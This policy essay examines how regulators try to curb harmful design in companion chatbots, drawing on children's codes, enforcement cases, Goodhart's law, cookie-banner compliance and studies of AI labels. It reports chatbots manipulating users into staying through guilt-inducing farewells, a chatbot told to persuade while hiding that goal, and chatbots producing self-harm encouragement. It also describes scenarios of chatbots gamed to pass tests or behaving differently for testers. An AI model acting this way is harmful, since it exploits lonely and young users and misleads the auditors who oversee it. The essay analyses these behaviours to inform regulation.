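Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome a clarification that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision. This could matter a great deal for farewell pressure. A companion chatbot that persuades a user to stay another ten minutes may sell nothing, but under this definition it would still have influenced a decision that consumer law protects.

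Another clause sets out when regulators should judge a practice by its effect on vulnerable people. It covers vulnerability caused by age, disability or a "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues approve of the recognition that circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal is more critical, because ordinary exhaustion, distress or loneliness can also change how people respond to commercial pressure. Under the proposed wording, a regulator might have to show that a user's loneliness was grave, which would be difficult when the company holds the conversation records.

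The EU KIDS Act, a separate proposal that the Commission published on 17 September 2026, would require makers of companion and general-purpose chatbots accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations except where necessary for safety. That exception would let it take account of an earlier mention of suicide, something New York's law might forbid.

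In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks how a company could test for dependence that may appear only after months. He also notes that the proposal does not expressly cover how companies train their models, although training can produce the agreeable, humanlike manner that makes a chatbot feel like a friend. The memory rule is easier to check, at least from what the chatbot says.

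### Britain's Children's Code

The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, or Children's Code, has a longer record than any of these proposals. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, wrote it and has expected companies to follow it since September 2021. It covers apps, games, social networks and other online services that people under 18 are likely to use, even if the services are not meant for them.

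The code has 15 standards for applying general data protection law to children. A company must consider children's best interests and assess the risks of its data use before launch. Privacy settings must be high by default, with location tracking and profiling off unless the company has a compelling reason to do otherwise. A company should not use children's data in ways shown to harm their wellbeing.

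The standard on nudging only prohibits companies from steering children into giving up unnecessary data or weakening their privacy settings. A large, bright "share my location" button beside a tiny "no thanks" would break it, but a chatbot that begs a child not to leave might not, unless it used the child's data to do so.

The ICO takes the code into account when deciding whether a company has broken data protection law. It can fine companies that break that law up to £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is higher. The code is not a separate law and has no fines of its own. Companies can try to show that they protect children's data in another way, but the risk of a fine under data protection law gives them a strong reason to follow the code.

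#### Counting product changes

Large companies changed their defaults in the months before enforcement began. Instagram made new accounts for under-16s private by default. YouTube turned off autoplay for users aged 13 to 17. TikTok stopped sending push notifications to 13- to 15-year-olds after 9 p.m. and to 16- and 17-year-olds after 10 p.m. An outside tester could check each of these changes with an ordinary account.

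Steve Wood's *Impact of Regulation on Children's Digital Lives* (2024) counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and 2024, with the most (42) in 2021. Wood had been a deputy commissioner at the ICO, and the research centre that published the study is a partnership with 5Rights, a charity that campaigned for the ICO's children's code. Both Wood and the centre had an interest in finding that the code worked, but other researchers can check the announced changes.

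The code probably contributed to the changes, given their timing. But the companies also faced pressure from American politicians and other European regulators, and they introduced many of the changes worldwide. Counting the changes also gives a minor new menu the same weight as private accounts for millions of teenagers.

The study did not measure children's wellbeing, and no published research seems to have isolated the code's effect on it. Doing so now would be difficult because companies changed their products in many countries at once, leaving no obvious comparison group for British children. The changes also coincided with the end of pandemic lockdowns, which affected teenagers' sleep, friendships and mood far more than a change to notification settings could.

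Researchers could have learned more if companies had introduced the changes in stages. If TikTok had switched off late notifications for a random half of 15-year-olds in June and the rest in September, researchers could have used a short survey in August to compare the two groups' sleep.

#### American versions

The British code interprets an existing data protection law, whereas American states had to create new duties. California copied much of the code in 2022, including its impact assessments and protective defaults, but courts have blocked parts of that law. Maryland passed its own version in 2024 and kept the requirement to assess risks to children.

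Later states moved further from the British model. Vermont's law sets a minimum duty of care, which requires companies not to use data and design in ways that foreseeably cause emotional distress or compulsive use among minors. Nebraska's law refers to particular features, including infinite scroll, notifications and rewards for frequent use. These laws are too new for there to be much useful evidence of their effects. Because they differ, researchers could eventually compare results across states, unless companies make the same changes everywhere.

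### Actions against chatbot companies

Regulators began acting against chatbot companies before most chatbot laws existed. Some of their cases concern a feature, while others concern what the company claimed or what the chatbot said.

| Action | Feature | Company's claim | Chatbot's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's fine on Replika's developer | Missing age checks | Inadequate privacy notice | Raised in the earlier order, not a ground for the fine |
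| FTC inquiry | Characters, monetisation and age limits | What companies tell users and parents | How companies test for and limit harm |
| Texas investigation of Character.AI and Meta | | Marketing as mental health support | Advice presented as professional |
| Kentucky's suit against Character.AI | Humanlike design and weak age checks | Statements about safety | Sexual material and encouragement of self-harm |

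Italy's data protection authority acted first, in February 2023, when it ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing replies unsuitable for children and a lack of age checks. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for using data without a valid legal basis, providing an inadequate privacy notice and having no age checks at the time of the 2023 order. Luka had since added checks, but the authority found them deficient. The fine did not depend on whether Replika's persona made people dependent, so it is weak evidence about the regulation of personas.

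In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm to children and enforce age limits. The FTC can demand this information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders are useful mainly because they give the FTC access to company information, which could include product experiments and incident records.

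American states have relied on consumer protection law. In August 2025, Texas opened an investigation into whether Character.AI and Meta had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Such cases are relatively easy to prove because an investigator can compare an advertisement with the facts. Kentucky brought a broader suit against Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that the company had misled the public about safety and exposed children to harm. If the suit succeeds, it may be hard to tell which feature mattered, because the complaint covers the whole product.

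Private lawsuits add to the pressure. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025, according to JCOTS. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to minors that month, after several families had sued and the FTC had begun its inquiry. The timing of this large change doesn't show which source of pressure caused it. It is also unclear whether the teenagers who lost their companions felt better, felt worse or moved to another chatbot. Character.AI's bankruptcy makes it harder for states to collect any penalty, even where their cases can continue.

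### Changes to products and changes in harm

The public record is much better on what companies changed than on how users fared afterwards.

| Rule or case | Change to the product | Evidence about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Epic Games | Clearer purchases and protective defaults | Refunds for past losses; no published count of later accidental purchases |
| Amazon Prime | Clearer way to decline and easier cancellation | Refunds for past losses; no published count of later accidental sign-ups |
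| TikTok Lite | Rewards withdrawn in the EU | No known measure of compulsive use |
| UK Children's Code | Many new defaults and tools | No known measure of its effect on wellbeing |
| Replika in Italy | Age checks, still deficient | No known measure of users' health |

The purchase cases come closest to showing a benefit, because in experiments dark patterns led people to accept offers they would otherwise decline. It is reasonable to infer that a clearer button prevents some unwanted subscriptions, even without a count of them. The same inference is much weaker for children's privacy settings and weaker still for chatbots. Kirk and colleagues found that a colder persona reduced attachment but did not improve health over a month, so a company could make the change a regulator wanted without making users healthier.

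This evidence doesn't show that the design codes failed, because small benefits spread over millions of children would be hard to detect without a study planned in advance, and nobody seems to have planned one. New York's S9051B takes effect in a few weeks, on 1 January 2027. If the state surveyed teenagers there and in a few states without similar rules before that date, and again a year later, it could learn more about how the law affects wellbeing than Britain has learned about its own code in five years of enforcing it.

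## What companies do when they are judged by a checklist

Surveying teenagers before and after New York's law takes effect would also pick up the effect of whatever companies build to replace the features they remove, which a count of product changes would miss. Login streaks, emotional farewells and memory may all help bring people back to a chatbot. A company that has to remove one still has the same investors and revenue targets, so it has good reason to look for a similar feature that isn't on the list.

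### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, and all four could affect chatbot rules.

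Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. Suppose a regulator scores 100 chatbots for safety and certifies the best ten. Each score depends partly on how safe the chatbot is and partly on luck with the test conversations, so some of the ten will owe their place mostly to luck. If safety and luck both follow a bell curve and contribute equally to the variation in scores, chatbots that score 20 points above average will typically be only 10 points safer than average. This happens even if nobody cheats, and no imperfect measure can avoid it.

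In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range stops holding outside it. Among today's chatbots, shorter sessions might correlate with less dependence. But a company that ended every conversation after three minutes would get an excellent score and cut off users while they were describing a crisis.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a regulator changes the measure without changing whatever made it informative. In the Canadian audit, self-harm conversations that mentioned a crisis hotline were much less likely to contain harmful material, perhaps because a chatbot that recognised the danger both mentioned a hotline and avoided harmful material. If a law required a hotline number in all such conversations, companies could add one with a simple filter. The rest of the reply might be no safer, and inspectors could no longer use a missing hotline to decide which transcripts to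 read first.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. A company might notice that testers usually use new accounts and say goodbye in stock phrases, and switch off farewell pressure for accounts that fit this pattern. Manheim and Garrabrant also put badly designed incentives in this category. Their example is a possibly untrue story from colonial India in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The chatbot equivalent might be an exemption for products that limit sessions to three hours. A company could end each session on time and send the user a notification ten minutes later.

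### When the replacement is worse

Suppose a companion app needs 10 units of engagement to stay in business. It gets 8 from a feature on the regulator's list, such as guilt-inducing farewells, and each of those units causes 0.5 units of harm. The other 2 come from an unlisted feature. When the regulator bans the listed feature, the company replaces those 8 units by using more of the unlisted one.

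| Harm per unit from the unlisted feature | Total harm before the ban | Total harm after full replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | (8 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.8) = 5.6 | 10 × 0.8 = 8.0 |
| 0.5 | (8 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.5) = 5.0 | 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 |
| 0.2 | (8 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.2) = 4.4 | 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 |

The ban is the same in every row, and the company complies with it fully. Whether it helps depends on the substitute.

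Whether the ban reduces harm also depends on how much of the lost engagement the company can recover. If the unlisted feature does 0.8 units of harm per unit of engagement but can replace only 3 of the 8 lost units, total harm falls from 5.6 to 4.0. The ban would increase total harm only if the company replaced more than 5 units. If the substitute is less harmful per unit than the original, the ban reduces harm even with full replacement.

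El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, draw a similar distinction between a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing a measure too far is useless for the real goal, and a strong one, where it does damage. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure is very far from the goal. A checklist that is usually slightly wrong is therefore less dangerous than one that is nearly always right but occasionally gives a terrible product a top score.

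Nobody knows how easily a chatbot company could replace a banned feature, but the farewell experiments give some idea. A curiosity hook, which New York's law probably permits, added about three times as many seconds to conversations as a message implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot, which the law probably bans. A company that dropped the banned message could therefore quite possibly make up all the lost time with a permitted one. But a curiosity hook is less likely to frighten people or make them feel guilty, so the ban could reduce harm even if users stayed just as long.

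### What websites did about cookie banners

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), offers years of evidence on how companies respond to rules on visible design. Since it took effect in May 2018, websites have needed visitors' freely given consent for tracking cookies, the small files that help advertisers follow people from site to site. Websites must also make refusing as easy as accepting.

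In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) used web archives to reconstruct the banners on 11,364 websites in 30 countries. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout the period, the share with an option to reject cookies rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024. The archives missed many banners, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. Still, most of these sites apparently had no reject option in 2024.

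French websites changed most after the regulator punished a specific design. On 31 December 2021, it penalised Google and Meta for not putting a "reject" button alongside "accept". By March 2022, 16% more French sites in the sample complied, and a further 22% did so by September. Dimova and colleagues saw no similar jump when the regulator published recommendations in 2020 or when the grace period for following them ended in March 2021.

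Across countries, having a reject option was more strongly correlated with published guidance (0.62) than with the number of enforcement cases (0.42). Countries that care more about privacy might have more of all three, so these figures don't prove that either approach works. The French example suggests that guidance may have little effect until companies believe the regulator will enforce it.

A cookie banner can include a reject button and still steer people towards "accept". Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR*, visited 2,579 websites and used a computer vision model to estimate how strongly each button drew the eye. They judged 45% of the relevant sites' banners fully compliant, but 38% of the compliant ones still drew more attention to "accept". So about 28% of the relevant sites had a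 banner that was both compliant and visually fair. Checking only for highlighted "accept" buttons would have found manipulation in 27% of the compliant banners, because other banners relied on the position or size of the buttons, or made "reject" a plain link.

*When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) reports that withdrawing consent was difficult on 57% of EU domains, and that sites introduced new dark patterns even as they updated their banners to comply.

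The cookie rules were still a partial success. A visitor who wants to refuse is better off with a small grey "reject" button than with none, so here the new design was probably less harmful than the one it replaced. But an inspector who counted only reject buttons would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

### Safeguards built for the audience

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied a related problem, which she called symbolic compliance. American employers responded to civil-rights laws by adopting anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures. Courts often came to treat these as evidence of fair treatment without looking closely at whether they worked.

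TikTok's time-limit tool may be an example from social media. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes internal documents that became public because Kentucky officials redacted a lawsuit badly. The tool prompted teenagers once they had used the app for 60 minutes in a day. In TikTok's test, their average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent."

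According to the documents, TikTok judged the tool by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* adds that, according to the lawsuit, the company planned to "revisit the design" if the tool cut teenagers' use by more than 10% (about 11 minutes). TikTok said the complaint quoted it misleadingly and took outdated documents out of context. The test result is hard to dismiss, even though the quotations come from the state's side of a lawsuit.

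TikTok would have earned full marks on a checklist for its default time prompt, and only the company's own experiment showed that the prompt hardly worked.

Buying compliance software can have a similar appeal. Dimova and colleagues found that the share of websites using ready-made consent tools rose from 12% in 2018 to 40% in 2024. In 2024, only 55% of banners from Cookiebot and 49% of those from OneTrust, two leading suppliers, had a reject option. The figure was 27% for banners that websites built themselves, so the software wasn't just for show, but buying it didn't ensure compliance.

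### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

The most common requirement in chatbot laws is a notice that the user is talking to an AI. New York's 2025 law requires one at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Companies can add these notices cheaply and inspectors can check them in minutes, but there is little evidence that the notices protect people who already know they are talking to an AI.

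Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a prominent label on 1,500 British adults. Each had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by an average of 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a label before the chat and a banner during it. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot.

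This is likely because people learned nothing new from the label. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including that it should persuade them and hide this goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. Disclosing the chatbot's goal therefore halved its influence, while the label alone had no effect.

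A companion app could similarly tell users that it earns more when they stay longer. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would reduce attachment. In the book-buying experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly change people's choices. The company would also have to describe its own motives honestly, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

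#### When a label does reduce closeness

Labels have some effect on people who would otherwise think they were talking to a human. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had German university students exchange answers to increasingly personal questions with an unseen partner for about 15 minutes. They told some students that the partner was human and others that it was an AI, whether or not this was true.

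Students who believed the partner was an AI wrote shorter answers and rated their closeness at 3.72 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.17 for those who believed it was human. But the students who believed it was an AI still felt about one point closer to the partner by the end than at the start.

This is good evidence for requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI when a user could mistake it for a person, but weaker evidence for repeated reminders in a companion app, whose users chose to talk to an AI. The students also saw the label in only one session, and Kleinert and colleagues excluded people with mental health problems, who may most need protection.

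#### How reminders might do harm

Two American researchers, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, think repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't human could make matters worse. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their February 2026 opinion paper. They argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to increase closeness, so a reminder might strengthen the attachment it was supposed to weaken.

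They also worry that telling people who are already isolated that their one source of support isn't real could make them feel even more alone. In the most extreme case, a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot, a wish that appeared in the last message of a young person who died by suicide.

These arguments are plausible, but a single message cannot show that reminders caused the wish, and the paper is not an experiment. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find out when companies should send reminders and when they should pause them, rather than abolish them. Fraser and colleagues point out that users can know a chatbot is artificial and deliberately set that aside to enjoy the conversation.

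For now, a notice at the start and an honest answer when the user asks seem sensible. Lawmakers should not count an additional reminder every three hours as a safeguard against dependence until someone has tested it on regular users for several weeks. They could also let companies delay the reminder while a user is discussing suicide, because the reminder could do the most harm then.

#### Reminders to take a break

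The evidence on break reminders is even thinner. TikTok's prompt reduced use by a minute and a half, and an executive described its separate "break" videos as "useful in a good talking point" with policymakers but "not altogether effective". In *Wearable AR for Restorative Breaks* (2026), nine of 16 participants ranked a plain reminder last among the ways of taking a rest they compared, and some found it easy to ignore. That study was small, did not involve chatbots and mostly measured preferences, so its results are only suggestive.

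Most break rules also make the mistake of treating each interaction separately. A teenager who talks to a companion for 50 minutes every night spends nearly six hours a week with it but never sees a reminder that appears after three hours. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that rules should instead track a person's use over time. California's new default limit of two hours a day for children comes closer to this than a three-hour reminder.

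### Distress after a feature disappears

Complying with a checklist can also harm users if a company removes a feature they depend on. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas describes research on two product changes, Replika's removal of erotic roleplay and OpenAI's replacement of an older ChatGPT model with GPT-5. He and his colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after each change. Both changes caused a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness and used more language associated with poor mental health. Some wrote as if their companion's personality had vanished. In both communities, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of distress and to want the old version back.

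Replika users were also asked how they would feel if they lost their companion. They expected to mourn it more than any other technology in the survey, and only a beloved pet more. They didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed than if they lost, for example, a favourite app, so the reaction looks more like grief than a customer's dissatisfaction.

People who post on Reddit after an update are probably among the most upset, and their posts don't show how long the distress lasted. Companies also made these changes to whole products, so the reaction is only a rough guide to the effects of a narrower rule. Few users would grieve the loss of login streaks, but removing a persona or a shared history can feel like replacing the companion with a stranger.

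Users' grief after a feature is removed is also evidence of attachment, so it can't by itself justify keeping the feature. If it could, the most habit-forming products would be the safest from regulation. But grief is a good reason to plan the removal. De Freitas advises companies to avoid abrupt updates, and Fraser and colleagues want gradual restrictions with adequate notice, which they say companies have failed to provide.

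New York will soon face this problem. According to a 2025 Common Sense Media survey that De Freitas cites, 13% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used AI companions every day. Unless companies phase in their changes, some teenagers in the state could find on New Year's Day that their companion no longer remembers them or says it cares. A few weeks' warning, a plain-language explanation and a way to reach a human counsellor would cost companies little. The warning should come from the company, because a companion could easily turn the announcement of its own disappearance into another emotional appeal.

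### Barring minors instead of redesigning the product

A company can also satisfy rules that protect minors by refusing to serve them. This may be cheaper than maintaining a second, safer version, and it meets every item on a checklist because no listed feature reaches a child. Character.AI took roughly this approach when it ended open-ended chat for minors, and Australia's code leaves the option open to providers of medium-risk systems.

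Keeping children out is the obvious answer for a product built around sexual roleplay, but for a general-purpose chatbot it would also take away homework help and possibly the only place where a teenager had mentioned being abused. Critics of Australia's age limit for social media similarly argue that it excludes young people from online spaces instead of making those spaces safer. Fraser and colleagues find this less worrying for chatbots, because the rules they studied still let children use systems that are less risky or have adequate safeguards.

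That reply assumes that teenagers will move to those safer systems. Some will give a false age, and others may find a small foreign app with no safeguards. The effect again depends on what replaces the thing removed, except that here the user chooses the replacement. A ban helps if most teenagers who lose access stop using companions or switch to something milder, but it does damage if enough of them move to something worse, and the company that barred them will have no record of that damage.

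An age ban also reduces the pressure on companies to redesign the product for adults. A lonely user still gets every feature on turning 18.

### Making a checklist harder to game

Lawmakers can define a feature by what it does. For example, they could ban any message meant to delay a user who has said goodbye, with an exception for safety. This would cover both emotional appeals and the curiosity hook, which a ban on emotional appeals alone would allow. The broader ban would still face free-speech objections.

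Europe has tried a functional definition for cookie banners, requiring that refusing be as easy as accepting in any layout. But Dimova and colleagues note that national regulators disagreed about whether the two buttons had to appear on the same screen. Such a definition therefore needs concrete examples that the regulator can update. New York's attorney general will have a limited power to add features, as would the European Commission under its proposed Digital Fairness Act, but neither can use it yet.

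Undisclosed test accounts are a more direct way to catch companies that behave well only when someone is watching. Regulators already do something similar when they send teenagers into shops to try to buy cigarettes, and researchers have tested chatbots by posing as ordinary users. TikTok's own staff used test accounts too. One employee followed several accounts that posted sad material and reported getting a stream of negative videos after 20 minutes.

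A company may still be able to recognise the testers, and software can easily treat visitors differently. Grossman and colleagues found that 13.9% of EU websites showed a different banner to visitors who appeared to be in the United States. A regulator should therefore use accounts of different ages, on ordinary phones in different places, and keep some active for months.

Changing the test questions makes it harder for companies to train a chatbot to pass. *EUDAIMONIA* already keeps its longer conversations private for this reason. A regulator that replaced every question each year couldn't tell whether chatbots had improved or the test had become easier, but it could replace half of them instead. A chatbot that did much better on the old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty would probably have been trained for the test. Retesting the top scorers with new questions would also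 show which had just been lucky.

None of these measures reduces a company's need to replace lost engagement. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* proposes separating emotional support from engagement metrics so that, for example, a company would not reward its model for keeping a distressed person talking. Companies that did this would have less reason to look for substitutes. But outsiders couldn't verify the separation without internal documents, and a company that sells advertising or subscriptions would still benefit from longer use.

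A regulator can best guard against harmful substitutes by checking on users as well as features. It could survey a random sample of a product's users every few months about their sleep, loneliness, time with friends and attempts to cut down. If their answers got worse after a company replaced a banned feature, the regulator would know to investigate, even if it had never heard of the replacement. To find out whether the replacement was responsible, the regulator could require the company to introduce the change for a random half of users first. With about 1,600 people surveyed in each half, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1 standard deviations.

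A survey of that size would miss rare harms such as suicides, so companies would still have to report serious incidents. The regulator should choose the sample and the questions, because a company could otherwise leave out its heaviest users or send the survey just after a pleasant conversation.

A law could require companies to publish the results of their experiments on safeguards and to try again when a safeguard barely works. No regulator seems to have tried this with chatbots, although companies already run the necessary experiments for their own purposes. TikTok, for example, measured the effect of its time limit to within half a minute.
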